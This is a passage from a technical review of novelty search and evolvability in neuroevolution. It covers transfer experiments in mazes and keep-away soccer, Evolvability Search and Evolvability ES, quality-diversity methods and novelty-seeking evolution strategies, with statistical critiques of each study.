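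In a last test, Velez and Clune placed a goal at one of 14 positions around the start and ran novelty search until a robot reached it or 2,000 generations had passed. The median number of evaluations was lower for the novelty networks than for the simple random networks for all 14 goals, and significantly lower for ten. Of the other four, three were among the goals farthest away, where the random networks had time to catch up, and one was so close to the start that finding it took little skill. Against random networks of matched size, the difference was significant for 11 goals.

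The novelty and reward-driven networks did not differ significantly on any of the 14 goals or in area covered. The novelty networks travelled farther at generations 10 and 45, but Velez and Clune discount these two isolated results. They welcome the overall similarity because nobody thinks reward-driven search is random, so novelty search can't be random either if its networks explore equally well.

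That is a fair answer to the critics of 2014, but a tie with reward-driven search is disappointing for the claim about evolvability.

### Skill and evolvability

A policy can do well in a new task because it already has a useful skill or because its mutated copies soon acquire one. Suppose a new maze is a row of ten rooms. Robot S stops in room 5, and its offspring all stop in rooms 4, 5 and 6. Robot V stops in room 1, and its offspring are equally likely to stop in any of the ten rooms. S has more skill, but V is more evolvable because its offspring vary more in where they stop.

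If the goal is in room 5, S solves the maze without any evolution. When the goal is in room 9, S's descendants need at least four generations because they move at most one room per generation, while V's first 250 offspring would almost certainly include one that gets there. The time taken to reach a goal therefore depends on both qualities, and how much each one matters depends on where the experimenter puts the goal.

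Velez and Clune's first measurement reflects only skill, because the population is then 250 copies of one network, with no offspring yet. Their novelty networks were clearly more skilled than random ones. The later measurements mix skill with evolvability, and in them the novelty networks' lead shrinks. A lineage that was also better at producing new behaviour would probably hold or extend its lead for a while. The shrinking lead is not conclusive, since a population that already covers much of the maze has less left to gain, but skill alone could explain all the results. Velez and Clune claim only that the networks acquired general exploration skills.

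Velez and Clune's novelty-search networks adapted no faster than their reward-driven ones, which is harder to reconcile with the offspring counts of Mengistu and colleagues. Mengistu and colleagues used the same algorithm and also compared policies that had solved the hard maze, but found that those from novelty search had more varied offspring.

One likely reason is that all of Velez and Clune's populations continued under novelty search in the second stage, and novelty search itself builds evolvability. When Doncieux and colleagues replaced an evolved population with random policies, the control runs soon regained their reachability and uniformity. If novelty search can do that from random policies, an advantage inherited from the first maze may not last long enough to be detected.

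With 50 runs per treatment, a standard test reliably detects only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either method. The reward-driven networks again came only from successful runs, the 16% that escaped the dead ends. A single run of reward-driven search on the hard maze would most likely leave the robot stuck below the goal, and Velez and Clune did not transfer any networks from such runs.

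### One genome or a whole population

Copying one network 250 times discards the variety in the population it came from, so the test covers only that network's skill and individual evolvability. Transferring the whole population also tests how different its members are from one another.

For example, suppose 25 policies move to a new maze and each has a 2% chance of solving it without modification. If the policies are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. If they are near-copies that succeed or fail together, it is about 2%. The first population looks far more adaptable, even if policies in both produce equally varied mutants.

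Novelty search spreads its population out, which should give it an advantage when whole populations are transferred to the new task, but not when single genomes are. Keeping the whole population is also more natural for somebody who wants policies for a changing world. But a good result from transferring the population would be evidence about the population, and not necessarily about how mutation affects any one policy.

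### Thirty-five easy mazes and two hundred harder ones

Shorten and Nitschke (2014), in *How Evolvable in Novelty Search?*, moved whole populations to a new task. They evolved robot controllers on relatively easy mazes, using either novelty search or reward-driven search, until a robot solved the maze. They then switched to a more complex maze and continued evolution with either novelty or reward. They tested all four combinations, which separates the effect of the first search method from the effect of the second. Velez and Clune could not separate these effects because they used novelty search for every second stage.

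There were 35 easy mazes and 200 harder ones. With two kinds of search in each stage, that makes 35 × 200 × 2 × 2 = 28,000 transfers. Each population had only 25 members. Shorten and Nitschke later dropped 37 of the harder mazes, leaving 163. The table gives the average number of populations, out of 35, that solved a new maze.

| Search in the second stage | Populations bred for reward | Populations bred for novelty | Difference |
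|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-driven | 3.55 (10.1%) | 3.28 (9.4%) | 0.27 |
| Novelty | 3.19 (9.1%) | 3.02 (8.6%) | 0.17 |

Populations bred for reward did better in both rows, contrary to the claim about novelty search, but the differences are tiny. If the averages cover the 163 remaining mazes, each is based on 5,705 transfers. In the first row, the populations bred for reward would then have succeeded in about 44 more transfers than those bred for novelty, or one more per 130. In the second row, they would have succeeded in about 28 more, or one per 200.

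As a rough check, we can treat every transfer as an independent trial. The standard error of each difference is then about 0.19 populations. The gap is 1.4 standard errors in the first row and 0.9 in the second, so neither would be significant at the 5% level. The same 35 populations face every maze, so the transfers are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. But comparing the two methods maze by maze removes the differences in difficulty between mazes and can detect a smaller effect.

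This is weak evidence that novelty search makes populations less adaptable. It is better evidence that novelty search produced no practically useful gain in adaptability in this set-up, because even with a generous margin of error, the gain would be at most about 0.2 populations out of 35.

The choice of search in the second stage made at least as much difference as the breeding. Switching that stage from reward to novelty lowered the number of successes by 0.36 for populations bred for reward and by 0.26 for populations bred for novelty. On Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, novelty search had succeeded in 39 runs and reward in 3. In this experiment, novelty search was slightly worse than reward even at solving mazes, so either these mazes were not very deceptive or something was stopping novelty search from working.

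### Was the population too small?

Doncieux and colleagues suspect that 25 policies were too few for mazes with narrow corridors, where most mutants may crash.

A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose one mutant in a hundred gets through a corridor. If each generation tries 25 mutants, the chance that at least one gets through is 22%. With 250 mutants, the size of Lehman and Stanley's maze population, it is 92%. The smaller search can try as many mutants by running ten times as many generations, but a parent near the corridor's entrance may not survive that long.

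In a small population, the novelty score also hardly reflects local gaps in behaviour space. With a population of 25 and the usual k = 15, a policy's nearest neighbours make up more than half the population until the archive fills, so the score measures how far the policy is from the population as a whole.

Still, the reply is only a conjecture. Doncieux and colleagues used populations of 100 in their maze and arm experiments and showed that larger populations evolve more varied offspring under novelty search. They ran no transfer test, so they have not shown that these populations adapt better. Repeating the 2014 study with 25, 100 and 250 policies would test the conjecture. If population size is the reason, the gap in the table should close and then reverse as populations grow.

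Another possible explanation is the way behaviour was described. Kistemaker and Whiteson had found, at a much larger scale of search, that describing behaviour by final position worked badly in a maze with many narrow corridors. Novelty search may also have had too little time. Shorten and Nitschke stopped the first stage as soon as a robot solved the easy maze, so if the maze was solved quickly, selection had few generations in which to favour evolvable lineages. More policies per generation would not fix this, and might make it worse by solving the maze sooner. Using harder mazes in the first stage, or running it for a fixed number of generations, would work better.

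If the reply is right that novelty search needs a large population and forgiving terrain to produce evolvability, then evolvability is not the automatic by-product that the title *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests. The arithmetic above would matter more for real robots, where every evaluation takes time and populations have to be small.

### General maze solvers

Shorten and Nitschke (2015), in *Evolving Generalised Maze Solvers*, compared reward, novelty and a hybrid of the two as ways to evolve controllers that can solve a broad range of mazes. Novelty and the hybrid did better than reward.

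The two studies need not contradict each other, because they tested different things. The 2014 study tested evolvability, by checking whether a population could evolve a solution to a harder maze. The 2015 study tested general skill, meaning whether a controller could cope with many mazes, as did the first measurement in Velez and Clune's experiment. Novelty search could easily improve one without improving the other. A policy that follows walls will work in most mazes, and novelty search should tend to favour it, since memorising a route leads to only one new stopping place. But this doesn't show that mutating the policy's weights would produce varied behaviour. The offspring of a good wall-follower may even behave much alike, because most small changes leave it following walls.

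### Keep-away soccer

The remaining early transfer studies come from the same research group at the University of Cape Town and use keep-away, a simplified form of robot soccer in which a team of keepers tries to hold the ball while a smaller team of takers tries to win it. The game gets harder with more players. In *Hybridizing Novelty Search for Transfer Learning*, Didi and Nitschke (2016) studied how genetic and behavioural diversity affect the transfer of evolved teams between versions of the game. Nitschke and Didi (2017) followed with a larger comparison in *Evolutionary Policy Transfer and Search Methods for Boosting Behavior Quality*.

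Teams first evolved for 30 generations with three keepers against two takers. The whole final population was then copied into a harder game, ranging from four keepers against three takers to six against five, and evolved for another 70 generations. For comparison, other teams evolved from scratch on each harder game for 100 generations, the same total. Each condition had 20 runs.

HyperNEAT, an extension of NEAT, evolves a single controller that all the keepers on a team share. The genome encodes this controller indirectly, as a small network that takes the positions of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The controller has 400 inputs and 400 outputs, one of each per square of a 20 × 20 field. Adding players changes the input values but not the size of the network, so a genome evolved in the smallest game runs unchanged in the largest.

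Five versions of the search differed in what they selected for:

- **Reward**, the average time for which the keepers held the ball.
- **Novelty** of team behaviour, which Nitschke and Didi described by the average number of passes, how spread out the team was, and the ball's average distance from the centre of the field.
- **A hybrid**, with a weight of 40% on novelty and 60% on reward.
- **Genetic novelty**, which rewards a genome for being different whatever its team does.
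- **A genetic hybrid**, which combines genetic novelty with reward in the same proportions.

Transfer helped nearly all of the methods. The hybrid that selected for both new behaviour and reward did best on every game, though in a few cases its lead was not significant. Novelty alone did significantly worse than reward alone, except with five keepers against four takers, where the two did not differ. Both versions that selected for different genomes did even worse. In the six-against-five game, the best teams from novelty search scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best hybrid teams scored between 0.65 and 0.70. The hybrid took ten generations on average to reach the 0.60 to 0.65 range, while novelty search took 83.

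Nitschke and Didi found that the final populations from novelty search were about as diverse in behaviour as those from the hybrid, but held the ball for less time. Variety can be useless in a team game because many ways of passing and spreading out lose the ball.

However, the study can't isolate evolvability, because it used the same selection method in both stages. The population selected for novelty in the first stage was also selected for novelty in the harder game, where success was measured by how long it kept the ball. It may have done poorly because its members adapt badly, or only because nothing in the second stage encouraged them to keep the ball. Selecting for novelty first and then switching to selection for reward, as Shorten and Nitschke did in one of their four conditions, would have distinguished these explanations.

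The study's measure of speed is also flawed, because it sets a lower target for weaker methods. Nitschke and Didi counted how many generations a transferred population needed to match the average that the same method reached without transfer. By this measure the genetic hybrid was the most efficient of the five, although its teams were among the worst.

Nitschke and Didi consider keep-away non-deceptive, which would explain why reward works well. They argue that no behaviour that lowers the team's score could be an essential step towards a higher one. This seems too quick, because a team just beginning to pass may lose the ball sooner than one that holds on to it, and passing is probably necessary against five takers. The hybrid's lead over reward also suggests that reward alone does get stuck.

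The genome's encoding may account for much of the successful transfer. According to Nitschke and Didi, Verbancsics and Stanley had already shown in 2010 that keep-away teams evolved for reward with HyperNEAT could move to other team and field sizes with no further evolution.

### Transfer tests since 2024

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the earlier comparison, which evolved one group of policies only for novelty and another only for reward, then moved both to a new task. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) notes that most methods combining novelty with an objective still work on one task at a time. Several recent experiments are similar to the earlier comparison but use different designs.

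Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, built two benchmarks for transfer. In one, networks imitate logic circuits that grow more complex while reusing the same parts. In the other, simulated robots face walls and obstacles, and the experimenter can swap the robot's body. Evolved networks often beat those trained by reinforcement learning, but transfer varied considerably among the evolutionary methods. These benchmarks would test novelty search better than another maze, since their tasks become harder in steps and share parts that a population could learn to reuse.

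Other tests keep a collection of finished policies and check whether any of them still works after a change. *AutoQD* (2025) does this for quality-diversity search, which gathers many different policies and keeps the best of each kind. It changes a robot's mass and counts the policies whose average reward stays above 70% or 90% of the best result on the unchanged robot. Most are expected to fail, and the method needs only some to succeed. *Habitats* (2026), which evolves the objectives that agents pursue, draws 15 policies at random from the final survivors, freezes them, and trains another policy to choose among them on ten new tasks. Neither test mutates the policies after the change, so both measure the variety of skills in a collection, which can be high even when the policies have no evolvability.

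*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) compares exploration methods in reinforcement learning by training a single agent until it masters one environment and then changing the environment. The change either replaces the known solution with another of about the same length, opens up a much shorter solution, or makes the solution longer and less rewarding. Tests of evolved policies could also vary the kind of change. Shorten and Nitschke only moved their populations to harder mazes, and evolvability may matter more when an old solution stops working than when it only needs extending.

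The closest recent test is in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, where the task keeps changing during a run. The paper compares a genetic algorithm that selects only for reward with one that also selects for novelty, in two environments. In MountainCar, a car gets no reward until it reaches a flag, and its observations become noisier. In DeepSea, only one path earns a reward, and each new task changes which actions follow it. The population also selected for novelty had more diverse behaviour in both environments, and its best member earned more reward over the run.

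This is good evidence that novelty helps a population cope with change, but the comparison is between reward alone and reward plus novelty. The researchers also chose the two environments because changing the task in them can trap a whole population in a dead end, the situation where novelty search has always done best. They suggest that diversity may help a population escape a dead end after the switch, or make it more likely that some member is already close to a solution of the new task. The second explanation is the effect in the example of the 25 unrelated policies, and it would work just as well if every policy's offspring behaved exactly like their parent.

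## Experiments that select for evolvability directly

Novelty search is meant to produce evolvability as a side effect. One way to judge the size of that effect is to compare it with the result of selecting for evolvability directly. A search that does this mutates each policy, measures how varied the offspring are, and uses the result as the policy's score. The first such method, Evolvability Search, produced clearly more evolvable policies than novelty search but needed about 200 times as many episodes. Later methods eliminated most of the extra episodes.

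### Evolvability Search

Mengistu and colleagues ran Evolvability Search on the same maze and walking robot as their novelty and reward-driven baselines, with the same population sizes and numbers of generations. In every generation it goes through these steps:

1. Make 200 mutated offspring of each policy in the population.
2. Run all the offspring in the task.
3. Count the distinct behaviours among them and give that count to the parent as its score.
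4. Throw the offspring away.
5. Choose parents by score and mutate them to form the next generation.

A policy's own behaviour does not affect its score. A robot stuck in a dead end scores well if its offspring end up in many different places, and a robot that stops on the goal scores 1 if all its offspring stop there too.

Mengistu and colleagues plot evolvability as curves without listing the values, so the table gives rankings for it.

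| Result | Evolvability Search | Novelty search | Reward-driven search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze runs that reached the goal, out of 50 | 49 | 50 | 3 |
| Evolvability of the maze population | Highest | Second | Lowest |
| Distance covered by the best walkers | Second | Farthest | Shortest |
| Evolvability of the walking population | Highest | Second | Lowest |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one between 49 and 50. Evolvability Search also came first when the researchers compared only each run's most evolvable policy, or only policies that had solved the maze.

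Evolvability Search was likely to win on the count it selected for, so the test in the larger, unseen maze is more informative. Offspring of the most evolvable policy from each Evolvability Search run visited significantly more of the new maze than the corresponding offspring from either of the other searches, although Evolvability Search had never selected for the area crossed. Part of the lead may come from skill, since the offspring of a good navigator will cover a lot of ground even if they all behave alike.

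The walking result is harder to trust than the maze result because the mutation settings evolved too, and selecting on the count immediately rewards lineages that simply mutate more. Mengistu and colleagues describe evolving these settings only for the walking robot, so the maze result probably doesn't have this problem.

Extra evolvability did not make the search better at its task. The more evolvable population did not walk as far as the novelty population. In the maze, Evolvability Search had to score about as many policies as novelty search before one reached the goal, even without counting the offspring. If novelty search succeeds because it makes policies evolvable, a method that makes them more evolvable should do better. Much of the extra variety may have been useless, such as new ways of falling over. Or novelty search may succeed mostly because of something else, such as its record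 of where it has already been.

### How indirect the pressure from novelty is

Suppose parent A's offspring behave in new ways half the time and parent B's 40% of the time, but the parents themselves behave identically and so have the same novelty score. Evolvability Search samples 200 offspring from each parent, and A scores higher than B in about 98% of comparisons.

Under novelty search, the difference shows only in the offspring that the parents actually have. If each parent has two, the average in the maze experiment of Doncieux and colleagues, A has more offspring on new ground than B 39% of the time, fewer 24% of the time, and the same number otherwise. Selection still favours A, but much less reliably, so its effect has to build up over many generations. That requires A's descendants to inherit its advantage.

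That weak signal takes little computation. Ordinary search in the maze runs 250 policies in each of 1,000 generations, or 250,000 episodes. Evolvability Search tests 200 offspring of each policy, which takes 50 million episodes, not counting any for the parents.

Mengistu and colleagues concluded that more computation would not let the other two searches match Evolvability Search, because in 5,000-generation runs their evolvability levelled off well below what Evolvability Search had reached. But the longer maze runs used only 1.25 million episodes, 2.5% as many as Evolvability Search used.

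The extra episodes could also go towards a larger population instead of a longer run. With 50 million episodes, novelty search could have had 50,000 policies in each of its 1,000 generations. Doncieux and colleagues found that larger populations evolve more varied offspring under novelty search, so this would be a fairer control. Until somebody runs it, the gap shows that novelty search at its usual population size falls well short of the evolvability it is possible to reach, but not how much of the gap is due to selecting for evolvability only indirectly and how much to using fewer episodes.

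Evolvability Search doesn't set an upper limit on evolvability either. Mengistu and colleagues ask whether evolvability is deceptive, meaning that reaching the most evolvable policies might require passing through less evolvable ones. If so, Evolvability Search would get stuck just as reward-driven search does. It also measures evolvability only one generation ahead. Gašperov and Đurasević propose "meta-evolvability search", which would select policies for their potential to become evolvable.

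To reduce computation, Mengistu and colleagues suggest using the method only occasionally, or using it to refine policies that novelty search has already found. They also suggest counting the different network structures that mutation can reach, which requires no episodes.

### Maximising variety with an evolution strategy

*Evolvability ES* (Gajewski, Clune and colleagues, 2019) selects for evolvability without any extra episodes. It builds on an evolution strategy (ES) that Salimans and colleagues published in 2017. That strategy keeps one central policy, with weights μ, instead of a population of separate policies. In each generation it makes thousands of randomly perturbed copies, z = μ + σε, where ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the perturbation. It runs every copy and shifts μ towards the copies that scored well.

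The rule for shifting μ follows in four steps:

1. The quantity to maximise is the average score of the copies, J(μ) = E[F(z)], where F is the score of one copy.
2. Moving μ changes this average only by changing how likely each copy is. The method therefore never needs the derivative of F, which a physics simulator may not provide.
3. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of a copy's probability rises at the rate (z − μ)/σ² = ε/σ as μ moves.
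4. The gradient is therefore ∇J = (1/σ) E[F(z) ε]. To estimate it, multiply each copy's score by its perturbation, average over the copies and divide by σ.

Gajewski and colleagues noticed that the same episodes also contain information about variety. In their variance version, the score of a copy is its squared distance from the average behaviour of all the copies, m:

J(μ) = E[(B(z) − m)²]

B(z) is the behaviour of copy z, for example the position where a robot stops. If behaviour consists of several numbers, the method adds up their variances.

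One complication is that m also changes when μ moves. That adds a term −2∇m · E[B(z) − m] to the gradient. Distances above and below an average cancel out, so the term is zero, and the rule keeps the same form as before:

∇J = (1/σ) E[(B(z) − m)² ε]

Suppose a policy has a single weight, σ is 1, and behaviour is the position where the robot stops on a line. Four copies give these results:

| Perturbation ε | Stops at B | B × ε | B² × ε |
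|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | 3 |

If the reward is B, the distance travelled in the positive direction, the four episodes give a gradient of −0.5, so the weight should fall. If the aim is variety, the same episodes give a gradient of 3 because the copies with higher weights stopped farther apart, so the weight should rise.

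### Variance, entropy and cost

Offspring split between two extremes have a higher variance than offspring spread evenly over the whole range. In a row of ten cells, an even split between cells 1 and 10 gives a variance of 20.25, while an even spread over all ten gives 8.25. The second version of Evolvability ES therefore maximises entropy, which is higher for the even spread (2.30 against 0.69 with natural logarithms).

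The entropy version estimates how common each behaviour is by kernel density estimation, the method of adding up hills that Gašperov and Đurasević later used to score novelty. The two versions produced similar results. One reason may be that Gajewski and colleagues rescaled behaviour to a standard deviation of 1 and used hills with the same standard deviation. Hills that wide make it hard to distinguish two clusters from an even spread.

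Evolvability ES uses relatively little compute because it measures variety only around the central policy. Scoring every copy by the variety of its own offspring, as Evolvability Search does, would multiply the number of episodes by the population size.

| Method and task | Calculation | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or reward-driven search, maze | 250 × 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Evolvability Search, maze | 250 × 200 × 1,000 | 50 million |
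| Novelty or reward-driven search, walking | 500 × 2,000 | 1 million |
| Evolvability Search, walking | 500 × 200 × 2,000 | 200 million |
| Evolvability ES, four-legged robot | 10,000 × 100 | 1 million |
| The same, if it scored every copy's offspring | 10,000 × 10,000 × 100 | 10 billion |

An ordinary evolution strategy maximises the average score of the copies of a central policy, so it prefers central policies whose neighbours are also good. Katona (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Evolution of evolvability for neuroevolution*, points out that the shortcut in Evolvability ES loses this preference, and that nothing in the method favours a central policy whose offspring are themselves evolvable.

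Katona tried to restore the preference by reusing each episode in the estimates for many copies. This works only if enough sampled policies are close to each copy, and the number needed roughly doubles with each added weight. Katona puts the practical limit below six weights, which is too few for neural networks.

### What Evolvability ES found

Gajewski and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, with 12 runs of each version. Half-Cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves only forwards and backwards. Its network has 74,246 weights, about 38 times as many as the largest policy in the experiments that sampled the offspring of novelty-search policies. They measured behaviour as the robot's final horizontal position.

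An ordinary evolution strategy, rewarded for moving forwards, found a policy whose randomly perturbed copies ran forwards. Evolvability ES found a policy for which about half of the perturbed copies ran forwards and about half ran backwards. These copies travelled 92.1% as far as the reward-trained ones with the variance version of Evolvability ES, and 93.9% as far with the entropy version.

The other robot, Ant, has four legs and can move in any direction. When behaviour was defined as the robot's final position on the ground, the copies ended up in a ring around the starting point, so a random perturbation could send the robot in almost any direction. The copies went 85.4% as far as the reward-trained copies with the variance version and 83.2% as far with the entropy version. Fewer of them than of the reward-trained copies ended within five units of the start, which suggests that perturbations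 broke fewer of the evolvable policies.

Useless variety was less of a problem here than in Mengistu and colleagues' walking experiment, because final positions can vary widely only if the robots travel. A method that maximises this variance therefore has to find working gaits.

These results show that highly evolvable policies exist among networks of this size and that a search can find them. Gajewski and colleagues also prove by construction that, for any two continuous policies, there is a five-layer network that random mutations flip between the two. None of this shows that novelty search finds such networks. Its score doesn't depend on how a policy's mutated copies behave, so it could miss a highly evolvable policy.

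They also tested whether evolvable policies speed up later evolution. They continued training the finished Ant populations with an ordinary evolution strategy that rewarded walking in one direction. After 5, 10 and 20 generations, these robots walked significantly farther than robots that started from random weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, though, because the evolvable policies could already walk. Starting from a policy trained to walk in a different direction would have separated evolvability from the ability to walk.

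One variant used two central policies to target population evolvability. The two specialised in different directions without being rewarded for it, but together they did not cover significantly more ground than one central policy.

### The comparison with meta-learning

Gajewski and colleagues also compared Evolvability ES with MAML, a meta-learning method with a closely related aim. Both methods search for weights that lead to many different skills, through learning in MAML and through mutation in Evolvability ES.

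MAML trained on two Half-Cheetah tasks, running left and running right, and received a reward at every time step. Evolvability ES received no reward, only the Half-Cheetah's final position. To adapt to a given direction, MAML made one gradient update, while Evolvability ES mutated its central policy 40 times and kept the best mutant.

The entropy version then ran significantly farther in the required direction than MAML. The variance version did not differ significantly from MAML and did significantly worse than the entropy version.

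The researchers also perturbed the MAML policies at random. The perturbed copies stayed closer to the start and varied less than those from Evolvability ES, and perturbations a quarter of the size led to the same conclusion. This is little evidence about which method is better, because MAML prepares a policy for gradient steps, not random ones. It does suggest that learning quickly and evolving quickly are different properties of a network, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

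### Reward and evolvability together

Evolvability ES ignores reward, so it helps only when the variety it produces includes the desired behaviour. An Ant that can be mutated to walk in any direction can also be mutated to walk forwards, but few tasks work this way. Katona and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with Quality Evolvability ES, which searches for a single policy whose offspring behave in varied ways and perform well on the task.

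Each perturbed copy gets two scores, its reward and its squared distance from the average behaviour. The method combines them by non-dominated sorting, which avoids choosing a weight for each. One copy dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Suppose four copies score (10, 1), (6, 6), (5, 5) and (1, 9). The second beats the third on both scores, so the third ranks last. None of the other three dominates another, so the method ranks them by how isolated they are, which preserves different trade-offs between reward and variety. The ranks then replace F in the gradient rule.

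Katona and colleagues ran at least ten repetitions on Ant and on Humanoid, a harder two-legged robot, in three kinds of task.

| Task | Ordinary evolution strategy | Evolvability ES | Quality Evolvability ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forwards | Slightly best on Ant | Best on Humanoid | Similar to Evolvability ES on Ant, in between on Humanoid |
| Walk in a direction given at the start | Good on Ant, fails on Humanoid | Ignores the instruction, so zero reward expected | Slightly better on Ant, some progress on Humanoid |
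| Walk forwards past a U-shaped trap | Stuck in every run | – | Escapes in every Ant run and most Humanoid runs |

In the Humanoid experiment on plain walking, selecting only for varied offspring produced better walkers than selecting for walking. This resembles the early successes of novelty search.

Novelty search has an advantage over direct selection in the trap. As a novelty population fills the trap, every position inside it loses novelty, so the pressure to leave grows. Quality Evolvability ES has no archive, so a policy whose offspring spread out inside the trap keeps the same score while it stays there. Katona and colleagues expect such a policy to remain stuck if the trap is large enough. They did not run novelty search for comparison, and they leave open whether the evolvability they selected for would carry over to other environments.

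### Novelty and evolvability in the same algorithm

Katona's thesis makes the comparison that the 2021 study lacked. It uses a version of MAP-Elites that produces new policies with evolution-strategy updates, which can optimize for reward, novelty or varied offspring. Katona ran each setting ten times and measured the entropy of the offspring of the most evolvable policy in the final map.

| What the search rewards | Ant | Humanoid |
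|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 8.3 ± 0.1 | 4.5 ± 1.5 |
| Reward and novelty | 8.0 ± 0.1 | 4.9 ± 0.5 |
| Reward, novelty and varied offspring | 8.1 ± 0.4 | 5.3 ± 0.4 |
| The same, with policies also keeping their places for varied offspring | 8.4 ± 0.1 | 5.7 ± 0.3 |

On Humanoid, the order fits the idea that novelty exerts a weak, indirect pressure and direct selection a stronger one. Entropy is logarithmic, so each step of 0.4 means about 50% more distinct behaviours. But the runs with reward alone vary so much that the first step could easily be due to chance. On Ant, adding novelty lowered evolvability slightly. The scores there may also be close to their limit, since the measured entropy of 10,000 offspring can be at most 9.2.

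Outside MAP-Elites, the thesis gives a weaker result for direct selection than the 2019 paper did. The offspring of policies from Evolvability ES had an entropy of 6.7 on Ant and 4.8 on Humanoid, against 6.6 and 4.7 for an ordinary evolution strategy that selected only for reward. The gap may be small because the copies of a fast runner end up far apart even when they all run the same way. The setup also differed from the 2019 paper's, with smaller networks and episodes a quarter as long. Selecting for evolvability can therefore produce hardly more of it than selecting for reward alone, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how evolvability is measured.

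Katona reports that MAP-Elites variants with evolvability added scored highest in nine of ten comparisons, across five measures and two robots. However, each comparison was between the best of eight variants with evolvability and the best of two without it. If all ten variants were equally good, one with evolvability would still score highest in eight of the ten comparisons on average. Katona concludes that the improvements were neither consistent nor transformational.

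### Successors since 2024

The recent paper *Meta-Learning an Evolvable Developmental Encoding* optimises the process that turns a genome into a finished product, rather than scoring a policy by its immediate offspring. The genome is a string of eight characters from a four-letter alphabet, which allows 65,536 genomes, and a neural network reads it while growing a maze of 16 × 16 tiles. Each network's score is the share of cells filled by a short MAP-Elites search over genomes, multiplied by the total quality of the mazes found.

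That search lasts up to ten rounds of 100 genomes, so the score reflects several generations of evolution. This partly answers the objection that counting offspring measures evolvability only one generation ahead. As training went on, the same short search found better and more varied mazes faster. But scoring one network takes up to 1,000 trials, which is practical for small mazes and much less so for robots that need a physics simulation.

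*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) puts the source of mutation inside the evolving network. One part of the network generates the weights of a policy, and another part generates random changes to copies of the whole network. How a lineage mutates is therefore heritable, so selection can act on it without anyone measuring evolvability. The self-adapting mutation settings in the walking experiments were a simple version of the same idea. In both, lineages may evolve to mutate less if selection rewards only a fixed objective.

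High evolvability may not require selecting for it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of large pretrained models, much as Evolvability ES does to its central policy. They tested 500 perturbed copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The copies were specialists, with some better at mathematics and worse at chemistry, for instance, and others the reverse. Ordinary pretraining had produced a network whose random offspring vary in useful ways. This fits the learning-theory account of evolvability, since pretraining exposes a network to very varied data.

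The share of useful offspring depends on the model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models with a set of mathematics word problems. The researchers tried 300 perturbations per model at several noise levels, kept the 20 with the highest scores and tested those again on new problems. They found perturbations that still helped in 12 of the 18 models. On average only a fifth of the selected 20 held up, so most of the apparent gains were probably luck in the first test. The same problem affects any method that picks policies by a noisy estimate of their offspring, including Evolvability Search, and the remedy is to measure the selected policies again with fresh offspring.

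## Novelty in deep reinforcement learning and quality-diversity search

The studies that sampled the offspring of novelty-search policies used networks of at most about 2,000 weights, while policies in deep reinforcement learning commonly have hundreds of thousands. Two forms of selection for novelty have been tried at that scale, novelty-seeking evolution strategies and quality-diversity search. Experiments with both have mostly measured reward, exploration or the variety of the stored policies, not the variety of those policies' mutants. A rare exception is Katona's comparison on Ant and Humanoid, in which adding novelty made little difference.

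### Evolution strategies that seek novelty

Conti and colleagues kept the evolution strategy (ES) of Salimans and colleagues, in which a central policy moves towards its best-scoring perturbed copies, and changed the score. All their algorithms use the same update:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) Σ sᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights, α the step size, n the number of copies and σ the size of the perturbations. Copy i has perturbation εᵢ and score sᵢ.

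| Algorithm | Score of a copy |
|---|---|
| ES | f |
| NS-ES | N |
| NSR-ES | (f + N)/2 |
| NSRA-ES | w·f + (1 − w)·N |

The reward is f, and N is the novelty score, measured against the archive with k = 10. Because f and N have different units, Conti and colleagues convert each to a rank among the copies before combining them.

NSRA-ES adapts the weight w during the search. It starts at 1, so the search follows reward alone at first. If the best reward has not improved for 50 generations, w falls by 0.05 and novelty counts for more. When the search finds a new best reward, w rises by 0.05.

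The novelty-seeking versions keep several central policies (five for the walking robot, three for Atari games) that share one archive. In each generation, the algorithm picks one of them to update, with probability proportional to its novelty. After the update, only the new central policy's behaviour enters the archive, because adding the copies' behaviours would mean thousands of additions per generation and make the neighbour search too slow.

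### The humanoid and the trap

The first test used a simulated humanoid with 17 motors, controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. Each generation ran 10,000 copies, and the robot's final position defined its behaviour. One version of the task rewarded travel in any direction. The other rewarded only distance in one direction and put a small three-sided enclosure in the way. The table gives the best policy's reward as the median of ten runs.

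| Task | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Enclosure in the way | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

On open ground, NS-ES earned about three quarters as much reward as ES without using reward in training. Novelty could work here because a robot has to walk to reach new places. Novelty was measured by final position, which leaves out other parts of the reward, such as saving energy, and this may explain the gap.

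Plain ES got stuck inside the enclosure in every run. NSRA-ES also entered, since it starts out following reward, but its weight on novelty then grew until it got out. It significantly beat both NS-ES and NSR-ES. Having several central policies probably helped as well, because when some lineages got stuck, the others earned more novelty for going around. Conti and colleagues did not separate the effect of having several policies from that of novelty.

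### Atari games

The Atari test covered 12 games with five runs each. The policies saw only the screen, but the novelty score compared the console's memory, 128 numbers per time step, over the whole episode. Longer episodes therefore tended to score as more novel.

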